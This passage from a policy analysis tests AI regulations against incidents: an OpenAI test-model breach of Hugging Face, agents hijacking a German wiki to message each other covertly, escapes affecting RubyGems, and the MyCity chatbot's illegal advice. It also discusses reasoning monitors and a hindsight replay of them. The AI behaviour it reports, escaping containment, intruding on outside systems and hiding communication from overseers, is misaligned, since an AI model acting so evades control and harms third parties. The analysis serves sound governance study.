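The Commission has not ruled out applying the Act. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. The Commission goes further in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), where it says the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *You Don't Have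 to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act's scope.

The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, because the danger arises before launch. Küsters's reading fits the text better for a model that its developer never means to release. In a mixed case like this one, the two readings are about equally strong. That may not change, because OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach anyway, so a court may never need to rule on whether it had to.

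### What the EU duties could have achieved

A report under Article 55 would have reached the AI Office after the attack was over, and the office could not enforce the duty until August. Other EU laws already require some victims to report. HSF Kramer explains that an organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, where feasible, and that the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires an early warning within 24 hours from the organisations it covers. Those duties apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

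A developer's report can identify the attacker, which the victim's report can't. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company but could not tell which model had attacked it. It contained the intrusion without that information, and OpenAI did not know which model was responsible until 20 July. A duty on developers to report quickly could have been rated "detected sooner" if Hugging Face's security team had needed to know the model to stop the attack.

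Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission takes to include loss of control. If that duty covers models from pre-training onwards, it was in force during the tests and did not prevent the breach. An enforceable duty might have been more effective. But the office's powers are designed for products on sale. Soares reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while a technology lawyer quoted by MLex says it cannot keep models off the European market. This disagreement makes no practical difference for a model that was never on the market.

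The Commission has since pursued the matter, sending its first information requests to more than 30 AI providers in late August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. The AI Office sent these because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). For the next incident, an analyst could assume a more active regulator than in July.

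### RubyGems, the German wiki and the Medicare portal

Three other OpenAI incidents and near misses help to show whether the result is peculiar to Hugging Face.

In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped during testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the event but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

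That spring, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI filed with the Commission this time, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. OpenAI publicly confirmed the takeover on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it.

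OpenAI informed the AI Office about a serious intrusion and a takeover with no measurable harm, but sent no formal report about RubyGems. Perhaps RubyGems was the least serious of the three, or the company may decide case by case under rules that let it defend either choice. Incident counts based on EU reports should allow for that possibility. They can also miss events like the wiki, because a duty to report cannot apply to an event the company has not noticed.

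The result for the Australian case, an agent's reported intrusion into a Medicare statistics portal, depends on what the agent accessed. If it only read statistics, the event was at most a near miss, and neither the state laws nor Article 55 would require a report. If it reached patients' records, the harm would be real, but the state laws would still require no report unless somebody was injured or the deception category applied. Article 55 would also have a gap, because its fundamental-rights category covers breaches of obligations under EU law, and an intrusion into Australian health records would mainly breach Australian law. The AI Office would have to rely on "serious harm to property" or on the Commission's cybersecurity reading.

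SB 53 would probably not require a report in any of the three cases. The Hugging Face result was therefore not unusual, since the state laws generally don't cover events in which a model escapes control but nobody is hurt.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047." One can test this claim by supposing only that Newsom signed the bill in September 2024. Wiener would then have had much less reason to write SB 53, so the test should not assume that both laws were in force.

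Wiener has a strong case on reporting. SB 1047's final text defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both describe the breach well, and neither requires deception or an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed one condition, instead of three, by arguing that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave.

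The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident to the Attorney General after learning of it or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. If the 72 hours began with the security incident of 5 July, the report was due on 8 July, the day the attack began in earnest. No state office would have stopped the attack in the next three days. But preparing the report might have put the team that saw the signs in May in touch with the people handling the July incident, which could have led OpenAI to stop testing. This is the most plausible way the bill would have helped, but it depends on OpenAI treating an outage as a possible safety incident, which it did not do in July.

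The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach is weaker. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The cybersecurity clause was mainly meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model, not to stop the model from attacking others. The ability to shut the model down would have helped only if OpenAI had known about the attack in time, and it did not find out until after Hugging Face had contained it. The bill would also have required developers to assess a model's dangers and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but only before using it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation". This exception is similar to the EU's research exemption. OpenAI was running an evaluation, although it might have struggled to show that the evaluation was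 reasonable.

The bill also required a yearly independent audit, beginning on 1 January 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the bill would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits and to require more measures against loss of control. But if the first audit was equally likely to happen on any date that year, the chance that auditors were there between late May, when the first signs appeared, and 8 July was about 12 per cent (43 days in 365). Auditors who came before late May could have criticised the test environment in general, but any who came after 8 July would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

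The table applies the six-step chain to the bill's duties as a whole.

| Step | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.5 | OpenAI's announcements do not give the models' training totals |
| Triggered in time | 0.95 | The main duties applied before training |
| OpenAI complies | 0.8 | A famous company could hardly ignore the law, but could write a thin protocol |
| Danger revealed | 0.7 | One team did see early signs |
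| Someone acts | 0.4 | In reality, testing resumed |
| Harm stopped | 0.6 | Agents got out again after OpenAI's first repairs |
| **Product** | **6%** | |

These estimates are rough, but under any reasonable set of them, SB 1047 is still unlikely to have prevented the breach. Wiener said "covered", which is a weaker claim, though readers could easily take it to mean "prevented". A former OpenAI employee made a different argument to Mission Local, estimating that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An earlier start might have led to better practice by 2026, but the bill's text can't show that it would have.

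### The opponents' answer

Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called the concerns behind it hypothetical. The breach has weakened that objection. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they still did not regret their position. Khanna wants federal regulation, including of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that he blames for the breach. Newsom's office said SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened.

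A federal law might reach more companies, but Congress has not passed one, so it could not have protected Hugging Face in July. The federal government had used other powers. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The delay did not stop the model from taking part in the breach, because the tests were internal. A delay can even lengthen the time a model spends inside the company, with fewer safeguards than its public version.

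Critics of regulation also point out that safeguards hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It had to use an openly downloadable model on its own servers instead. *Cybersecurity*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank unrelated to cep, cites this as a reason not to rush into new laws that could delay models needed for defence. Under this method, each blocked request counts as a false alarm. The incident is a good argument against requiring crude filters on every cyber question. It is a much weaker argument against the duties that matter here, such as containing a test properly or reporting an escape, because they would not have blocked Hugging Face's requests.

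### The compute threshold

The findings on the state laws so far all assume that those laws covered the models. SB 53 and its counterparts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold until the end of 2026, and generally covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million.

OpenAI describes the lead model as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no number of operations. "Scale" may refer to the size of the model rather than the computing power used to train it. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so a heavily retrained model crosses the threshold more easily, but an outsider would still have to guess whether this one did.

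A threshold set in training operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a certain level of hacking ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. Next year, a model with the same ability would take about 7 × 10^25 operations and would no longer legally count as a frontier model, though it would be just as dangerous and more companies could afford to train one.

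The compute threshold severely limits incident reporting. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests in 2026. If those models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, none of the four categories of critical safety incident could apply to them, even if someone had died. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover many more such models, and the Commission does not have to rely on that threshold.

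When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he similarly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection gets stronger as training methods improve. But the laws that he and the governors of New York and Illinois later signed use the same 10^26 threshold, so they share the weakness he found in SB 1047.

### The verdicts

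The table applies the New York and Illinois laws, including the Illinois audits, as if they had been fully in effect in July 2026, and SB 1047 as if Newsom had signed it. The reporting column shows whether the rule required a report, not whether one was made.

| Rule | Prevented | Detected sooner | Reported | Overall verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No; in force, and the breach happened anyway | No | Probably not required | No effect, medium |
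| New York RAISE Act | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Probably not required | No effect, medium |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unlikely; depends on when the audit took place | Possible, if auditors learned of the signs in May | Probably not required | No effect, medium |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | About 6 per cent | Possible, if the duty to report had connected OpenAI's teams | Probably required, if the model was above 10^26 operations | No effect, low; "reported only" if the model was in scope |
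| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No; in force but not yet enforceable | No | Disputed; OpenAI told the AI Office | Reported only, low |

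## Scoring hundreds of incidents against the EU AI Act and NIST guidance

The Hugging Face breach was a single, well-documented incident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) scored 480 incidents, with much less evidence about each. It reports some alarming percentages that are hard to interpret, though they are easy to quote.

### From 1,365 records to 480

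The researchers started with the 1,365 records then in the AI Incident Database and kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026. A text search followed by manual review left 1,123 that were relevant to how organisations manage AI systems after launch. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation cut the number to 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480.

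They scored these incidents against nine provisions. Two come from the EU AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after launch, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Five come from the NIST AI RMF. The other two come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and cover automated decisions and data breaches.

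Software scored the incidents by searching the text of each report for keywords and combining the results with database fields such as how the incident came to light. It counted words like "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system. For each provision that applied, it rated the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

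| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after launch (EU AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Report of a serious incident (EU AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Withdrawal or suspension of the system (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% |
| GDPR duties | Insufficient evidence in 92.2% of 219 applicable incidents |
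| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Evidence in 0.4% |

Organisations had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5 per cent were at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues concluded that organisations should start with internal monitoring, and based a four-phase compliance framework on it.

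### Silence scored as failure

News reports seldom cover a company's tests or internal monitoring, so a company that monitored its system carefully can get the same score as one that did nothing.

The researchers found evidence of a system being shut down in 57.5 per cent of cases, of monitoring in 9.4 per cent, and of a data protection impact assessment in 0.4 per cent. These figures follow what journalists tend to write about. Shutdowns are news, monitoring rarely is, and hardly any reporter asks for an impact assessment, so the ranking could look much the same even if every organisation in the sample had done all three.

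The study also treats silence inconsistently. It mostly counts silence as non-compliance under Article 72 but as "insufficient evidence" under the GDPR, so it rates only nine of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applies (4.1 per cent) as non-compliant. Had the researchers scored both in the same way as Article 72, the GDPR's non-compliance rate could have been as high as 96 per cent. The results therefore can't show that organisations obey one law better than the other, and they give little support to the researchers' suggestion that the GDPR's stronger enforcement makes a difference.

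Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence can reflect poor reporting rather than poor conduct, but they argue that either one weakens public accountability because outsiders can't check what happened. That is fair, but it makes the 77.1 per cent a finding about the public record. The figure supports the statement "The reports show no monitoring in 77.1 per cent of incidents", but not the phrase "77.1% non-compliance", which also appears in the paper.

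The paper also claims that 99.6 per cent of incidents lacked an impact assessment, which works out at all but two of 480. By the researchers' own count, the GDPR applied to only 219 incidents, so the claim includes at least 261 where the GDPR didn't require an assessment. The paper explains its coding for nine provisions, but Article 35, which covers impact assessments, isn't one of them.

### Duties that did not yet apply

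None of these organisations could have broken the EU's high-risk duties, because those duties had not taken effect when the paper appeared in May 2026. The Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 or later. The earliest incidents in the sample happened four years before the EU adopted the Act.

"Non-compliant" can therefore only mean that an organisation did not visibly do what the Act would later require. Like a count of drivers who wore seat belts before the law made them, such scores show how much behaviour a law might change, but not whether people will obey it. Mumtaz and colleagues also describe the remaining problem as mainly one of implementation, because the formal rules exist. Their data can't support that for the EU AI Act, since nobody yet had to implement Article 72.

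Article 72 also binds only providers of high-risk systems, but the researchers calculated the 77.1 per cent figure (370 of 480 incidents) without excluding other systems. In many of the 370 incidents, the provider would have no monitoring duty under Article 72 even after 2027.

Excluding misuse makes sense for this article, because someone using AI for fraud would not file a monitoring plan. It makes less sense for the NIST guidance, because a company that makes a voice-cloning tool could reasonably track fraud committed with it as a risk. The step that removed misuse and misinformation cut the sample roughly in half, so the percentages don't describe AI incidents in general.

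A simpler problem with the NIST results is that most of the labels are wrong. The table compares them with the wording of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| Label in the study | What that NIST category covers | Where NIST puts the practice scored |
|---|---|---|
| Manage 1: monitoring | Prioritising and responding to known risks | Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 |
| Manage 2: response | Planning to increase benefits and limit harm, including responses to unknown risks | Broadly the same place |
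| Manage 3: communication | Risks from suppliers and other third parties | Manage 4.3 |
| Manage 4: withdrawal | Plans for response, recovery and communication | Manage 2.4 and part of Manage 4.1 |
| Govern 4: accountability | A culture that considers and communicates risk | Govern 2 |

An organisation that followed Manage 3 as written, by checking its suppliers, would get no credit for it in this study. The keyword results may still be useful, but they don't measure compliance with the numbered categories.

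### The gap between internal and external detection

The difference between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent is the study's most striking result, but part of it comes from how the study defined compliance. The researchers decided whether an organisation had complied with Article 72 by looking at monitoring keywords and at how the incident was detected. They then compared compliance between incidents detected in different ways. Some detection methods therefore made an organisation more likely to be counted as compliant, whether or not it had met the article's requirements.

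Of the 24 internally detected incidents, 21 were at least partially compliant, compared with 24 of the other 456. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 0.1 per cent. A large gap is expected because one measure helps to define the other.

The researchers take some comfort from a similar pattern under the NIST framework, where the figures are 95.8 and 58.1 per cent, but the two scores are not independent. The 21 and 24 compliant incidents add up to 45, or 9.4 per cent of the sample. That is exactly the share with continuous monitoring under NIST, so the same evidence probably produced both numbers.

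Mumtaz and colleagues caution that their scores are no substitute for a legal ruling and that twenty-four incidents is a small group. They add that organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed quietly. They estimate that internal monitoring could raise compliance with the EU AI Act from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent, but warn readers not to treat this as a causal effect. They also want someone to check the automated coding against expert judgement. They don't mention the circular definition, which is more damaging than any of these limitations.

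A better comparison would use an outcome that is not part of the definition, such as how long the harm lasted. If internally detected incidents ended after two weeks on average and the others after six months, that would be evidence that monitoring helps, though some of the gap might still be due to better-run organisations.

### How much could the Act's strictest tiers reach?

In *How is AI harming us?*, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository sort the same database of 1,600 incidents by the EU AI Act's levels of risk. They report that 5 per cent of the incidents involve uses that the Act would prohibit and 26 per cent involve high-risk systems.

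The Act's two strictest tiers, the bans and the high-risk duties, could together reach at most roughly 31 per cent of the incidents in the database, or about 500. Being in scope is only the first of the six steps from a duty to an averted harm, and many of these incidents happened outside the EU. If the two tiers averted a quarter of the incidents in scope, they would avert about 8 per cent of the whole database. The Act's lighter transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose models might affect some of the other 69 per cent.

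If 26 per cent of the 480 incidents above also involved high-risk systems, Article 72 would cover about 125 of them. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had removed the scams. Even if the share were twice as high, nearly half the incidents would fall outside the monitoring duty.

A language model sorted the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool, in which the model summarised the reports on each incident, classified the risk and gave a short reason. The tool also rated its confidence, since some reports have too little detail to classify. Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for around 20 per cent of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

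The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful but very small check. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then settled their disagreements to produce agreed answers. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two people's kappa for the EU risk level was only 0.56. Four of the eight language models tested scored below zero against the agreed answers, which is worse than chance.

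The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human answers at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the clarifications came from mistakes on the same 10 incidents that the researchers used for the final test. They plan to keep a separate set of incidents for future checks.

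The 31 per cent figure could easily be off by several percentage points. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3 per cent of incidents in the prohibited tier and 35 per cent in the high-risk tier, for a total of 38 per cent. New incidents and differences in sorting may together explain the change. The 31 per cent also isn't a strict limit, because the models in the June study underestimated the risk level slightly more often than they overestimated it.

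### Testing voluntary guidance on New York City's chatbot

The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so it has no legal scope to dispute and no start date that could be postponed. The analyst asks whether the organisation had adopted the guidance, and what would have changed if it had adopted all of it.

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a good case because NIST published the framework in January 2023, eight months before the launch. The chatbot answered business owners' questions using Microsoft's AI service and the city's web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that it said employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, though landlords may refuse vouchers in rare circumstances. Reporters found these answers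 by testing the chatbot themselves, and neither they nor the city's auditors identified anyone who had acted on them, so this counts as a near miss.

NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023) named the NIST framework as a possible model for the city's own policies and listed NIST among the organisations city officials had consulted. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023) announced both the plan and the chatbot pilot on 16 October. Although the chatbot was already running, the plan gave the city up to 12 months to begin work on a risk assessment process and up to 24 months to begin monitoring AI tools in use.

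| NIST function | What NIST recommends | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set risk procedures and make named people responsible | Published its plan after the launch and was still developing the risk review two years later |
| Map | Record the relevant laws, the system's limits and the cost of errors | Warned users that answers might be wrong |
| Measure | Test in realistic conditions, document the tests and monitor the system in use | Tested in 2023, but gave auditors only a one-page summary; by 2025, produced weekly accuracy reports |
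| Manage | Decide whether to launch, and have a way to switch the system off | Launched, kept the chatbot online after the errors became public, and added stronger warnings |

**Govern.** The city had been told about this gap before the launch. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that a February 2023 audit found the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". In October 2024, NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) still listed the monitoring of tools in use as "To Come". A year later, NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2025) listed both monitoring and risk assessment as "In Progress", with draft documents being tested in several projects. The city had adopted only part of the framework, mostly in documents rather than in practice.

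**Map.** People would ask this chatbot about the law, and a wrong answer could lead to a worker losing wages or a tenant losing a home. Officials had some idea of the danger. At a panel in March 2024, the commissioner for small business services mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit, and added, "That can't happen to government." A written assessment might have turned that general worry into a list of questions the chatbot had to answer correctly.

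Under **Measure**, NIST recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. The reporters found serious errors by asking about tips, cash and rent, so a competent test with similar questions would very likely have found them too. A fair estimate of that probability is 0.9. The New York City Comptroller (2025) audited MyCity and found that the summary of the 2023 test had too little detail to show whether testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

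**Manage.** Finding the errors would not have been enough, because the city kept the chatbot running after learning of them from the press. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and the city added a warning not to treat answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot still told users they could rely on it for professional business advice. Delaying a launch is less embarrassing than withdrawing a product, so the chance that the city would have held the chatbot back if it had found the errors first might be 0.4.

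Multiplying the two estimates gives a 36 per cent chance that the guidance would have prevented the wrong answers if the city had adopted it before launch. The verdict is "no effect" with low confidence, which rises to high confidence under the partial adoption that actually took place.

NIST's guidance is weak here because it recommends a decision about whether to launch but sets no minimum accuracy and leaves each organisation to choose its own tolerance for risk. The city could have followed all four functions, written down that 95 per cent accuracy was good enough, and launched the same chatbot. It claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy in its reply to the audit. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. Users asked about 2,200 questions that July and August. About 110 of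 the answers would have been wrong at 95 per cent accuracy, and about 330 at 84.8 per cent.

The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested the cut. The city was also slow with the wider work. Smart Cities Dive reports that when state auditors followed up on their 2023 audit, they found all three recommendations only "partially implemented". The monitoring of accuracy and bias was among the unfinished tasks.

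### A better coding design

MyCity also shows that keyword coding can miss monitoring that a news report doesn't mention. The Markup's April 2024 report mentions no internal monitoring, so a keyword search of it would probably have led to a score of "non-compliant". The auditors later obtained weekly reports on the chatbot's accuracy, so the city was monitoring it by 2025, though not well. The August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors got different answers to the same question.

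Of the 70 users who rated an answer that July and August, 50 (71 per cent) gave it a thumbs-down. The city instead said that negative feedback hovered around 2.25 per cent of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200. That wrongly counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but neither calculation shows where.

A scoring scheme needs a separate code for "not reported". Coders should use "not met" only when a source, such as an inquiry's finding or the organisation's own admission, shows that the organisation failed to do what a rule requires. They also need a code for "out of scope", and should decide whether a rule applies before scoring an incident against it.

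With these codes, the analyst can give a range for the share of incidents where monitoring was in place. In the sample of 480, 45 incidents showed evidence of monitoring. If the reports on the other 435 don't mention monitoring, the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 100 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. The analyst can narrow the range by drawing 50 of those 435 cases at random and investigating them through questions to the companies, public records requests and court files. If 20 of the 50 turn out to have had monitoring, the best estimate for the whole sample is 46 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 34 to 58. In practice some companies won't answer, which widens the range again.

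People with legal training should code the incidents, because deciding whether a provision applies is a legal question. They also need the provision's wording and a written definition of what counts. Such a definition is hard to write for monitoring. In a report for NIST, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring's best practices and even its common terminology as still at an early stage.

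Two coders should score each incident independently, and the study should publish how well they agreed. A raw percentage is not enough. Suppose each coder marks 90 per cent of incidents "not reported" and 10 per cent "met", and they agree on 90 per cent of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The ordinary, unweighted kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

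kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

That is only moderate agreement, despite the 90 per cent figure. The same formula gives about 0.3 for the recheck in the New South Wales study of public-sector systems.

Mumtaz and colleagues chose automated coding because manual coding at this scale would be impractical. Their concern is reasonable, since at an hour per incident, two people coding the whole sample would need 960 hours in total, or about half a working year for one person. But they could code 100 incidents in 200 hours and use these to check a language model, which could then code the rest. The model should quote the passage behind each score, so that a person can quickly reject a score based on the suspension of a police officer rather than the software. If researchers also use the 100 incidents to improve the model's instructions, the check will have the same flaw as MIT's.

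## Hindsight bias and the record of such forecasts in transport safety

Two coders can agree on every incident and still both be wrong, because they know how each incident ended. Psychologists have measured how that knowledge distorts judgement. The distortion matters most at two steps between a duty and an averted harm, where the analyst estimates whether anyone would have seen the danger and whether anyone would have acted on it.

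### Three experiments on judging after the fact

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Some students read no outcome, while others read that one of the four had happened, which was usually untrue. Students who read that the British had won gave that result a 57 per cent chance on average, compared with 34 per cent among those who read no outcome. In all 24 such comparisons, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

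Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points when students had to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and 8.7 points when they had to guess what uninformed students would have said. An analyst who asks what a competent manager would have concluded at the time is attempting the same task.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurka account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who had read no outcome rated it at 4.3. The same effect probably makes the email that Robbie Miller sent to Uber executives five days before the Tempe crash seem like a clearer warning now than it did when they received it.

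The effect is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. One with 890 people found a moderate effect, and the catalogue records the other two as failures. Other experiments, including some with surgeons and nurses, also support the existence of hindsight bias, so dismissing it would be rash.

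Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for AI incidents, but an analyst can use it to see how much a verdict depends on hindsight. In the Tempe case, the estimated chance that a review would have revealed the danger was 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Halving the odds gives a chance of 0.43, which lowers the overall chance of prevention from 13 to 10 per cent. If the estimate that someone would have acted needs the same correction, the overall chance falls to about 6 per cent.

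A related error is to judge a decision by its result even when the risks were known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, decisions scored 0.7 points higher when they succeeded. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

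Hindsight bias can affect how people judge OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. The decision may well have been bad, but hardly anyone would have examined it if the update had turned out harmless.

The experiment closest to rule testing is in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They played 76 students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could employ an operator through the winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

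One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 24 per cent of them would have hired the operator. The other group heard it at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told this group to consider only what the city knew when it decided, but 57 per cent still found that the city should have taken the precaution.

Half of the trial group also heard a warning about hindsight and an instruction to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made no real difference, as 56 per cent of them blamed the city, compared with 58 per cent of those who heard no warning. The result is a problem for the method, because telling analysts to "remember to correct for hindsight" is roughly the same instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the techniques that had worked elsewhere required people to state reasons for other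 outcomes or list facts supporting them, and even these only reduced the bias. An analyst should therefore write out at least two ways the event could have ended harmlessly before estimating any probabilities.

The study is limited because its participants were students who decided alone, and because a trial may prompt people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. But people judging an AI company after a scandal are in a similar position to the trial group.

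The outcome can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when a decision-maker knew things that the person judging the decision does not, a bad result is a reasonable clue that the decision was bad. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for not systematically considering when an outcome is informative. If a company refuses to publish its test results and its model then causes harm, the harm is some evidence that the tests were poor. Once an inquiry has established what the company knew, the harm adds much less evidence.

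### OpenAI's replay of its monitors

In August 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitoring system it had deployed by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag signs of trouble, but they were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

OpenAI says in the same statement that, while investigating, it raised its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". This is a sensible way to search old records. It is a problem only if OpenAI then used the improved monitor to show that the incident would have been caught. In the statement, OpenAI does not specify whether the replayed version included the improvements, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

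A safeguard that engineers adjust after an incident will nearly always catch that incident. Suppose they try 20 versions of a monitor, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of catching any given incident. The chance that at least one version catches the incident they are studying is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. They choose that version and report a success, but its chance of catching the next incident is still 30 per cent. Real engineers learn something from each failure, so the improved monitor is probably better than the old one, but replaying the same incident can't show how much better.

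Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include checking its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* repeats the claim about the earlier page.

Even if the page had gone out, someone would still have had to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes action more likely, but OpenAI also wrote it after the breach. If a rule had required such monitoring in July, a low-confidence verdict of "detected sooner" would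 be fair. A verdict of "prevented" would also require evidence that staff would have stopped the tests.

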